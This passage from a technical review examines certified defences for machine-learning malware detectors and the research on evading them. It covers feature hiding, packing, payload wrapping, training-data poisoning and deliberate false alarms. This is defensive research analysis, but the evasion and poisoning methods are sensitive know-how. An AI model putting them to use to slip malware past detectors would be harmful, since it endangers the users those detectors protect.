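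The published condition for additions, $n_m \ge n_b + \Delta$, is slightly too weak. Suppose a file has three malicious windows and one benign window, and the last malicious window is only partly full. Appending one window's worth of bytes gives $\Delta = 2$, and since $3 \ge 1 + 2$, the file counts as certified. But the new bytes can flip the partly full window and also create a benign one, leaving two malicious windows and three benign ones. Padding the sections prevents this case, but adding a section also changes the file's header and can flip a window there. Counting altered windows twice, as the condition for overwriting does, would fix the condition. Most files have so many windows that the correction would hardly change the results.

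Gibert and colleagues used about 77,000 Windows programs of up to 1 MB, collected in 2019 and 2020. With MalConv and windows of 512 bytes, certified accuracy was:

| Size of the edit, as a share of the file | Overwriting | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are much higher than Saha and colleagues' because the windows are far smaller, so even a small file has many of them. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. Gibert and colleagues say the typical loss is about two points, but this fits the test files better than the validation files. Their version of AvastConv, another network that reads raw bytes, lost about 2.5 points on the test files and 11.5 on the validation files, a difference they don't explain.

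They also attacked 500 malicious files by adding sections from harmless programs. Ordinary MalConv detected 26.2% of them, while the window vote detected 96.2% and had a certificate for 93.4%. Detection dropped sharply when the added content was at least as large as the original file. An attacker can easily add that much, especially to a small program.

### Deleting nearly every byte

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify against edits scattered anywhere in a file. They measure the size of an attack by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. Their detector makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, and runs MalConv on what remains. With a deletion probability of 99.5%, a copy keeps about one byte in 200.

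Suppose the attacker overwrites $r$ bytes. A copy that happens to lose all $r$ of them is the same as a copy of the original file with those bytes deleted. If $q$ is the deletion probability, this happens with probability $q^r$, so the attack can affect at most a share $1 - q^r$ of the copies. If MalConv labels a share $\mu$ of the original's copies malicious, the share after the attack is at least

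$$\mu - (1 - q^r)$$

For 100 changed bytes, $0.995^{100}$ is about 0.61, so up to 39% of the copies contain a changed byte. If 95% of the copies were malicious before the attack, at least 56% still are. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound also holds when the attacker inserts and deletes bytes, which is harder because the file's length changes. Requiring at least half of the votes gives the largest number of edits that the certificate covers:

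$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log q} \right\rfloor$$

Even if every copy is malicious, this comes to only 138 bytes at a deletion probability of 99.5%. The ceiling depends on neither the size of the file nor the quality of the classifier, and it is no higher for an attacker who can only insert bytes. A higher deletion probability raises it but leaves the classifier less to read:

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median number of edits covered |
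|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. A certificate for 68 edits lowered accuracy by less than one point on Sleipnir2, which comes from public sources, but by 12 points on VTFeed, which comes from VirusTotal.

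The detector can't examine every possible copy, so it samples on the order of 1,000, which gives the certificate a small chance of being wrong. Window voting avoids this because it examines every window.

Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file lets the certificate cover more edits to malware. Huang and colleagues certified a median of 582 edits for malicious files this way without losing accuracy. By their formula, this means flagging a file when only about one copy in 20 looks malicious. The guarantee is then weaker for files the detector passes as benign, but this matters little against evasion.

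At the 99.5% setting, the median certificate covers 137 edits, or about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues defend certificates of this size with a test of YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns. In 83% of the matches they examined, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most such rules with an edit that small. Gibert and colleagues object that attacks on machine-learning detectors usually involve thousands of bytes. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, four of the six attacks made far more changes than the certificate covers, which supports this objection. Their detector still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks, although this is an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

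Gibert and colleagues also compared window voting with random deletion. Under an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, random deletion with MalConv detected 66.0% of the files and window voting detected 85.2%. Gibert and colleagues set the deletion probability to 3% and attributed this value to Huang and colleagues, whose reported settings range from 90% to 99.9%. At 3%, the formula doesn't certify robustness to even one edit, so the comparison is weak evidence about the detector Huang and colleagues designed.

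### Noise on EMBER features

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to detecting attacks in network traffic. In every test, the share of correctly classified traffic that withstood the attacks was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Certified accuracy is lower partly because it also counts errors that the classifier makes without an attack.

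In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth the EMBER features instead of the bytes. They divide the 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To make each noisy copy of a file's features, they keep a random 80% of the groups and set the rest to zero. They then add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$) to 10% of the remaining features. Boosted trees classify 50 such copies, and the majority label is the prediction.

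Giri and colleagues calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a copy gets the majority label, and from it a radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are malicious, $p$ is about 0.78 and $R$ is about 0.23. They conclude that changing the features by a straight-line distance of less than 0.23 cannot alter the verdict.

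The formula comes from Cohen and colleagues' work on images and assumes that every copy has Gaussian noise on every feature. A slightly altered input then produces almost the same spread of copies as the original, so the vote can't change much. In Giri and colleagues' scheme, each feature stays in a copy with probability 0.8 and, if it stays, receives no noise with probability 0.9, so its exact value appears in 72% of the copies.

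A simple tree is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose it labels a copy benign if one feature is above 1.005 and malicious otherwise, and the feature's value in some malicious file is 1. The copies then fall into three groups:

| The feature in the copy | Share of copies | Label at 1 | Label after a rise to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 20% | Malicious | Malicious |
| Exact value | 72% | Malicious | Benign |
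| Value with noise | 8% | About half benign | About half benign |

Before the change, about 96% of the copies are classified as malicious, so the formula gives a radius above 0.23. The certificate is invalid, because raising the feature by only 0.01 causes about 76% of the copies to be classified as benign, and the file evades detection. No other formula based only on the votes could give a valid certificate, since changing one feature can alter 72% of the copies, which is enough to change the majority. Deleting groups could support a certificate against changes within a single group, but only if each copy lost more than half of the groups.

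A valid radius of this size would also cover very little. With 50 votes and $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula never gives a radius above about 0.3. Adding one string to a program raises EMBER's string count by 1, which exceeds that radius unless the features are rescaled, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling.

Giri and colleagues' experiments don't fill the gap left by the proof. They altered malicious programs with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code but keeps its behaviour. The unprotected trees still detected 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed version. The rewriting barely affected the features, so it was a weak test of the defence. They nevertheless conclude that such rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors.

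Detection rates differed only when they also disturbed the feature vectors at random. With 40% of the groups disturbed, the unprotected trees detected 84.1% and the smoothed trees 99.6%. But the smoothed trees had been trained on similar disturbances, and the changes were not designed to evade detection. The altered vectors also may not correspond to working programs.

### Checking the classifier itself

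Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box and counts its predictions, while verified training analyzes the classifier's internal calculations and trains it until a proof succeeds.

Chen and colleagues applied this to PDF documents in 2020. A PDF is a tree of objects, and an attacker can insert or delete a subtree, meaning an object and everything below it. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method certifies classifiers against such changes with convex over-approximation, a technique from image recognition. The technique calculates a range that contains every score the attacker could produce. If the whole range is above the threshold, no allowed edit can evade detection.

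The range may also include scores that no attacker can reach. In a hypothetical classifier with a threshold of 0, the score is $3a - 2b - 1.5c$, where each letter is 1 if a certain object is present and 0 otherwise. A malicious file has only $a$, so its score is 3. An attacker who can insert either $b$ or $c$, but not both, can lower the score only to 1. A method that bounds each feature separately includes both insertions, so its lower bound is −0.5 and it cannot certify the file. Such methods never certify a file wrongly, but they can fail to certify a robust one. Training against the calculated range reduces these failures.

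The later work by Chen and colleagues (2021) proves properties for every possible input instead of one file at a time. Besides monotonicity and the high confidence property described earlier, they define three more:

- **Stability.** Changing one chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- **Redundancy.** To evade a confident verdict, the attacker must change features from several groups at once.
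- **Small neighbourhood.** A small change to all the features, measured against how much each normally varies, moves the score only slightly.

Stability is useful for features that an attacker can both raise and lower, which a monotonic classifier can't protect. One such feature records whether a website uses certain hash functions, which can be a sign that it secretly mines cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. The site's owner can hide these functions by renaming them. If that feature can change the score by at most 0.1, renaming the functions can't stop the classifier from flagging a site that scores more than 0.1 above the threshold. The possible change in score adds up when the attacker changes several such features, so this certificate also covers only a limited number of changed features.

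The classifier is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations of the required properties. In Chen and colleagues' example, the score must not fall as a website uses more web workers (background processes that can mine in parallel). A solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks this requirement and finds that a site with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three. Training then continues under the constraint that the rule for one worker may not add more than the rule for three. These steps repeat until the solver proves that no violating pair exists. The procedure always ends, but it may not find a classifier that satisfies the requirements.

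Chen and colleagues tested it on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and about 423,000 web addresses posted on Twitter. Enforcing all five properties on the spam account detector lowered its detection rate by 5.4% and raised its false positive rate by 0.1%, compared with ordinary boosted trees. That detector uses only a handful of counts and flags as features, so the loss could be quite different for a malware detector, which uses thousands.

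### Any amount of some edits, or a little of any edit

The one direct comparison between window voting and a monotonic design is hard to interpret. Saha and colleagues found that MalConv with non-negative weights had an accuracy of 88.4%, almost ten points below their version with four windows, and that some attacks still evaded it. But non-negative weights don't make every network monotonic. Many networks calculate separate malicious and benign scores, then use softmax to convert the difference between them into probabilities. If added content raises the malicious score from 2 to 3 and the benign score from 1 to 4, the verdict changes to benign even though neither score has fallen. Gibert and colleagues report this fault in a publicly released non-negative MalConv and left that design out of their tests. Saha and colleagues describe MalConv as ending in a softmax layer, so their non-negative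 version may have had the same fault.

Monotonic and smoothing-based certificates fail against different attacks. Swapping CreateFile for CreateFileEx lowers a feature count and can void a monotonic certificate, but it may change only a few bytes, well within the limit that random deletion certifies. Adding ten megabytes of harmless content exceeds the limits of all the smoothed detectors but doesn't help malware evade a monotonic one.

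A vendor could run both kinds of detector and flag any file that either one flags, as Incer and colleagues did with a monotonic and an ordinary classifier. An attacker would then have to make changes that fall outside both threat models, but adding a large section and swapping one call might be enough.

The accuracy costs below come from different datasets and measures, so they show only rough sizes:

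| Certificate | Edits covered | Size limit | Holds for | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic classifier with monotonic features | Those that can't lower a feature | None | Every flagged file | 0 to 13 points of detection in early tests, a fifth of F1 for MalSets |
| Window voting (Saha and colleagues) | Overwriting in one place | 256 KB with eight windows, for 41% of files | One file at a time | 0.8 points with eight windows, 8.4 with 24 |
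| Window voting with padded sections (Gibert and colleagues) | Overwriting, appending and new sections | Less than half the file overwritten, or less than its own size added | One file at a time | Up to about 4 points on test files |
| Random deletion (Huang and colleagues) | Inserting, deleting and overwriting bytes anywhere | At most 138 bytes with 99.5% deleted and an even vote | One file at a time, with a small chance of error | 2.4 points on Sleipnir2 |
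| Smoothed EMBER features (Giri and colleagues) | Any change to the features, as claimed | At most about 0.3, as claimed, but the proof fails | One file at a time, as claimed | None measured |
| Verified global properties (Chen and colleagues) | Changes to chosen features | Depends on the property, none for monotonicity | Every input | 5.4% of the detection rate for five properties, on spam accounts |

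## What can still get past a monotonic detector?

Adding content can't get malware past a monotonic detector with monotonic features, so an attacker has to lower a feature's value. Microsoft says that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade its monotonic models. How hard that is remains in dispute. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their threat model. They call it feasible in one passage, but in another they call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem.

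They also write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features, which isn't quite right. If adding a string $s$ to an app's strings can never lower the score, then removing it can never raise the score:

$$f(S \setminus \{s\}) \le f(S)$$

Every removal therefore either helps the attacker or changes nothing. In MalSets, removing a string changes nothing if that string doesn't supply the largest value at any of the 200 positions. Suppose three strings have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at one position. Removing the second or third leaves the pooled value at 0.9, but removing the first lowers it to 0.7. An attacker who knows the model can look for the strings that supply the largest values and ignore the rest.

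### Hiding features in Android apps

An attacker can remove the feature for a web address or an API call without deleting the address or call itself, by obfuscating the program, which makes it harder to read but keeps its behaviour. If an app stores an address in scrambled form and restores it at run time, a static detector no longer finds the address, although the app still uses it.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, present an attack that can both add and hide API calls, web addresses and other parts of an Android app. They tested it on Drebin's linear classifier, Sec-SVM and two detectors that group API calls into broader categories, APIGraph and MaMaDroid. With full knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker always evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM. It had to change one feature on average for Drebin and about six for Sec-SVM. An attacker who could only submit apps and see the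 results, at most 40 times per app, had these success rates:

| Target | Apps from 2018 | Apps from 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 94% | 96% |
| Sec-SVM | 96% | 95% |
| APIGraph | 95% | 85% |
| MaMaDroid | 100% | not tested |

None of the four detectors is monotonic, and the attack could use additions as well as hiding. The results therefore don't show how often hiding alone would succeed, which is what matters for a monotonic detector.

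Scano and colleagues' tests of altered apps weaken an argument defenders often make, that removing features is harder for attackers than adding them because removal risks breaking the malware. The researchers installed the original and altered versions on a physical phone, operated each for four minutes, and compared the error logs and API calls. Earlier researchers had mostly checked that an altered app could be installed and started.

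| Attack | How it changes the app | Apps that behaved as before |
|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | Adds and hides individual items | 46 of 50 |
| Code copying (Pierazzi and colleagues), repaired | Adds code from harmless apps | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | Adds code from harmless apps | 28 of 50 |
| ADE, an attack from 2020 | Adds and hides individual items | 8 of 50 |

The third row comes from the tests with limited queries, and the others come from attacks with full knowledge or from published apps. For the second row, the text of the paper gives 38 instead of 32. Scano and colleagues had to repair the code-copying attack twice, because its original software built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin, none of which ran properly, and built no apps against Sec-SVM.

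Copying large pieces of code broke apps more often than DroidBreaker's small changes did, even though some of those changes hid features. It also made apps about 24% larger, compared with 0.17% for DroidBreaker. So adding content can break an app, and removing features isn't necessarily riskier.

The poor result for ADE shows that hiding features takes careful engineering. Scano and colleagues have now done that work and released their code, so later attackers don't have to repeat it and may need little effort to hide features.

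Some features are still harder to hide than others. In the attack with full knowledge, DroidBreaker left a feature in place if hiding it meant changing more than five parts of the app. It also hid only API calls that earlier researchers had listed as suspicious. A designer might prefer features that malware needs in many places, because the attacker has to hide every occurrence to switch off the feature.

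Scano and colleagues also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, with at most ten queries for each. On average, 27% of its scanners flagged the original apps. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, lowered this to 22%, and DroidBreaker lowered it to 13%. So hiding and adding features also works against commercial products, at least as VirusTotal runs them.

### Is packing a giveaway?

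Packing can hide most of a program's features at once. Defenders reply that packing is itself a warning sign, and a monotonic detector can count it as one. Whether this is enough to flag a program depends on how much other evidence the packer hides.

Take an invented linear detector with a threshold of 4. A malicious program's features add 5, so the detector flags it. Packing hides features worth 3.5 and switches on a "packed" flag worth 2:

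$$5 - 3.5 + 2 = 3.5$$

The packed program evades detection. If the packing flag had a weight of 3, the program would score 4.5 and the detector would catch it. But a harmless packed program whose other features add 1 would then score 4, and the detector would classify it as malware too.

*Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) measured how packing malware with UPX affects detection by boosted trees trained on EMBER features. Packing raised the detection rate for unpacked samples from 67.2% to 88.1%. For other samples that were already packed with UPX, unpacking lowered the rate from 89.3% to 66.1%.

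A less common packer combined with added data got malware past all three detectors tested, although some of the packed programs no longer ran properly. A single flag for any packer, like the one Incer and colleagues used, helps only if the extractor recognises the packer.

Treating packing as a warning sign also causes false alarms. *Machine learning evasion contest*, by the antivirus testing company MRG Effitas, describes packing the Windows calculator with UPX. At least one machine-learning scanner on VirusTotal flagged the packed file, and two other packers caused more detections. Most antivirus products can unpack files from known packers before scanning them, but a slight change to the packer can defeat this step. According to MRG Effitas, most machine-learning scanners don't unpack files at all.

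### The 2019 evasion contest

The same company helped run a public contest in August 2019. According to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious Windows files and full access to three detectors: MalConv, a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, and boosted trees using EMBER features. They earned a point each time an altered file evaded a detector and still behaved like the original in a sandbox.

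About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one detector. William Fleshman, lead author on the paper that had proposed non-negative MalConv, won with all 150 points. Another contestant reached the same score a few hours later. Ceschin and colleagues also report evading all three detectors with all 50 files.

The non-negative network let through altered versions of every malware file, even though its threshold was strict. Endgame, the security company that supplied the models, had set the thresholds so that each detector caught all 50 original files, which caused both versions of MalConv to flag more than half of harmless files. Ceschin and colleagues found that the non-negative version flagged 87.7% of the programs and 80.6% of the shared libraries on a fresh Windows installation.

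The network in this result wasn't monotonic, so the result doesn't disprove the certificate. Ceschin and colleagues got malware past the network by appending strings from harmless programs, which can't work against a monotonic detector. They describe the network as ending in a softmax with an output for each class. As explained earlier, that design can let added content lower the malware score.

Their full score, however, came from a method that could also defeat a truly monotonic detector. They put each malicious program inside a new program that releases it at run time, and then added harmless content. The original is still in the file, but an extractor that reads the import table records only the outer program's imports and misses those of the malicious program.

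Ceschin and colleagues suggest that extractors search files for embedded programs. This would recover the missing features unless the attacker had encrypted the embedded program. They also built versions that download the malicious program when run, which leaves a static detector almost nothing to find. They didn't enter these in the contest because its sandbox had no internet access.

Contestants had to work with finished files, but Endgame notes that real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it. The certificate for Gimenez and colleagues' 40 features doesn't cover such changes.

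### What a sandbox recovers

Dynamic analysis can recover much of what packing hides, because the program has to unpack itself before it can act. If a monotonic model scores the log of the running program, as Kaspersky's does, harmless activity later in the log cannot lower the score.

But a monotonic model can only detect malicious activity that appears in the log. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly because many recent malicious apps detect emulators and evade analysis on them. A program that downloads its malicious part will also look harmless in a sandbox without internet access.

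Monitoring tools can also miss API calls, which lowers a count just as removing the calls would. Two of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed the behaviour test did so because the tool that recorded API calls couldn't reconstruct the full record.

### When the extractor misreads a file

The certificate also holds only if the extractor finds everything the operating system will use. Ceschin and colleagues point out that Windows ignores some header fields and resolves contradictory sizes when it loads a program. It therefore runs some damaged files that a stricter parser might reject or read differently. If the parser skips a section that Windows loads, the detector loses the features in that section even though the malware behaves the same.

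In their tests, giving malware the header values of harmless programs caused only six evasions. That experiment concerned fields that Windows ignores, so it doesn't measure the damage from sections that a parser fails to read. They recommend that Windows refuse files whose contents don't match their headers, such as those with more sections than the header declares. This would protect every detector, but it could also block some badly built legitimate programs.

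Android tools have similar problems. Two apps that Scano and colleagues tested contained protection against being taken apart and rebuilt. When a standard tool did this without making any other changes, the apps lost essential files. A feature extractor that relies on the same kind of tool might miss those files.

A designer can deal with visible failures by giving the highest score to any file the extractor can't read, so an attacker gains nothing by making the parser crash. This keeps the detector monotonic, but every harmless file with a damaged header causes a false alarm. The rule also doesn't help when the parser misses part of a file without reporting an error.

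Faults can also occur before extraction. MRG Effitas found that fewer antivirus products detected some contest files after contestants added sections to them. It guessed that some products save time by checking simple properties, such as the number of sections, before running a full scan. If a product used such a check to decide whether to run its monotonic model, an attacker could add sections until the product skipped the model, and the model's monotonicity would not prevent the evasion.

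### Averaging a monotonic score with an ordinary one

Vendors usually run several models and combine their results. Suppose a vendor averages the score of a monotonic model with that of an ordinary one and flags files that reach 0.5. An attacker adds strings from a harmless program, as some researchers did in 2019 with strings from a computer game, according to Microsoft. In this invented example, the scores change as follows:

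| | Monotonic model | Ordinary model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After additions | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.425 |

Averaging a monotonic model's score with a non-monotonic model's score doesn't make the combined verdict monotonic. Malware can evade detection if the non-monotonic score falls enough to bring the average below the threshold, even when the monotonic score rises.

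A weighted average can keep part of the guarantee. Let $m$ be the monotonic score, $u$ the ordinary score, $w$ the weight of the monotonic model and $\tau$ the threshold, with all scores between 0 and 1. Additions can at worst push $u$ down to 0, and they can't lower $m$. The vendor therefore flags the file under any additive attack if

$$w\,m \ge \tau$$

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a file needs a monotonic score of 1 to have a guarantee, so almost no file has one. If the monotonic model's weight is 0.8, a monotonic score of 0.625 is enough, which covers the program in the table. But the ordinary model can then add at most 0.2 to any score, so it gives the vendor much less help with unaltered files.

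Incer and colleagues flagged every file that either model flagged, which keeps the whole guarantee but causes more false alarms. MRG Effitas and Endgame both recommend several layers of protection, and MRG Effitas expects more false alarms as a result. If a later layer can overrule the monotonic model, as may be the case in Microsoft's ensemble, the attacker can target that layer instead.

### Malware that the detector misses anyway

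An attacker doesn't need to evade a detector that already misses the malware. If a detector catches a share $D$ of unaltered malware, and attacks succeed on a share $A$ of what it catches, it stops

$$D\,(1 - A)$$

of all malware when every file comes with an attack. A monotonic detector has an $A$ of 0 within its threat model but usually a lower $D$.

At the detection rates that Incer and colleagues measured, their ordinary classifier would stop more malware than their monotonic one if attackers could evade it with fewer than about 17% of the malware files it would otherwise detect. For the versions trained in February 2014, this threshold was about 27% by June, because the monotonic classifier's detection rate had fallen proportionally more than the ordinary one's.

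Attacks on ordinary detectors often succeed far more than 27% of the time. Even random additions evaded the Android detectors of McFadden and colleagues 59% of the time on average. However, attackers may not alter all their malware. At a 59% success rate, Incer and colleagues' ordinary classifier would stop more malware overall if fewer than about 29% of malicious files contained such additions. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different platforms, but the value of a certificate depends on how common the attacks are.

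New malware families create the same problem without any attack, because the certificate can't help until the detector flags them.

### False alarms on purpose

Monotonicity makes one kind of sabotage easier. Let $M$ be the features of a malicious app that the detector flags, and $B$ the features of a harmless one. If somebody adds all of $M$ to the harmless app, then

$$f(B \cup M) \ge f(M) \ge \tau$$

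and the detector must flag the result, as Herzog and colleagues point out. The added features don't have to do anything. An ordinary detector might give enough weight to the harmless features to pass the app, but a monotonic one can't.

A saboteur would have to get the content into a program that other people use. For example, the maker of an advertising library could put suspicious strings in the library, and they would then appear in every app that uses it. Adding harmless code wouldn't lower the apps' scores, so their developers would have to remove the library or ask the antivirus vendor for an exception.

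Exceptions don't have to weaken the certificate. Endgame notes that the contest models lacked the lists of known good and bad files that real products use. If a vendor identifies harmless files by a cryptographic hash of their exact contents, an attacker can't get malware onto the list by adding content. An exception for every file that contains a certain library would be unsafe, because an attacker could add that library to malware.

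### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison the training data by planting malicious-looking content in harmless files that will become part of it. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't prevent this and leave the problem for future work.

Suppose a string occurs in 90 malicious and 10 harmless training files, so it is strong evidence of malware. The attacker publishes 800 harmless apps that contain it, and the vendor correctly labels them harmless. Now only 10% of the files with the string are malicious. An ordinary linear model might learn a negative weight for the string and treat it as a sign of harmlessness. A monotonic model can lower the weight only to 0, which limits the damage from each poisoned string.

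But a weight of 0 still removes that string as evidence. If the attacker's malware depended on it to reach the threshold, the retrained detector no longer flags that malware. The new model is still monotonic and an inspection of its weights would find nothing wrong, but its certificate covers less malware.

MalSets kept its F1 score when Herzog and colleagues included attacked apps in the training data. They altered only malicious apps and labeled them correctly, so the experiment didn't test this kind of poisoning.

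Hiding features can also affect an app's label, because many datasets take their labels from VirusTotal. One of the datasets that Scano and colleagues used counts an app as malicious only if more than ten scanners flag it. They report scanner counts for six malware families, all of which averaged at least 17 detections before the attack. After DroidBreaker's changes, four of the families averaged fewer than ten, so many of the altered apps would no longer be labeled as malware under that rule. Incer and colleagues expect a detector to learn through retraining which features attackers can't remove, but this requires the training data to include altered malware with the right label.
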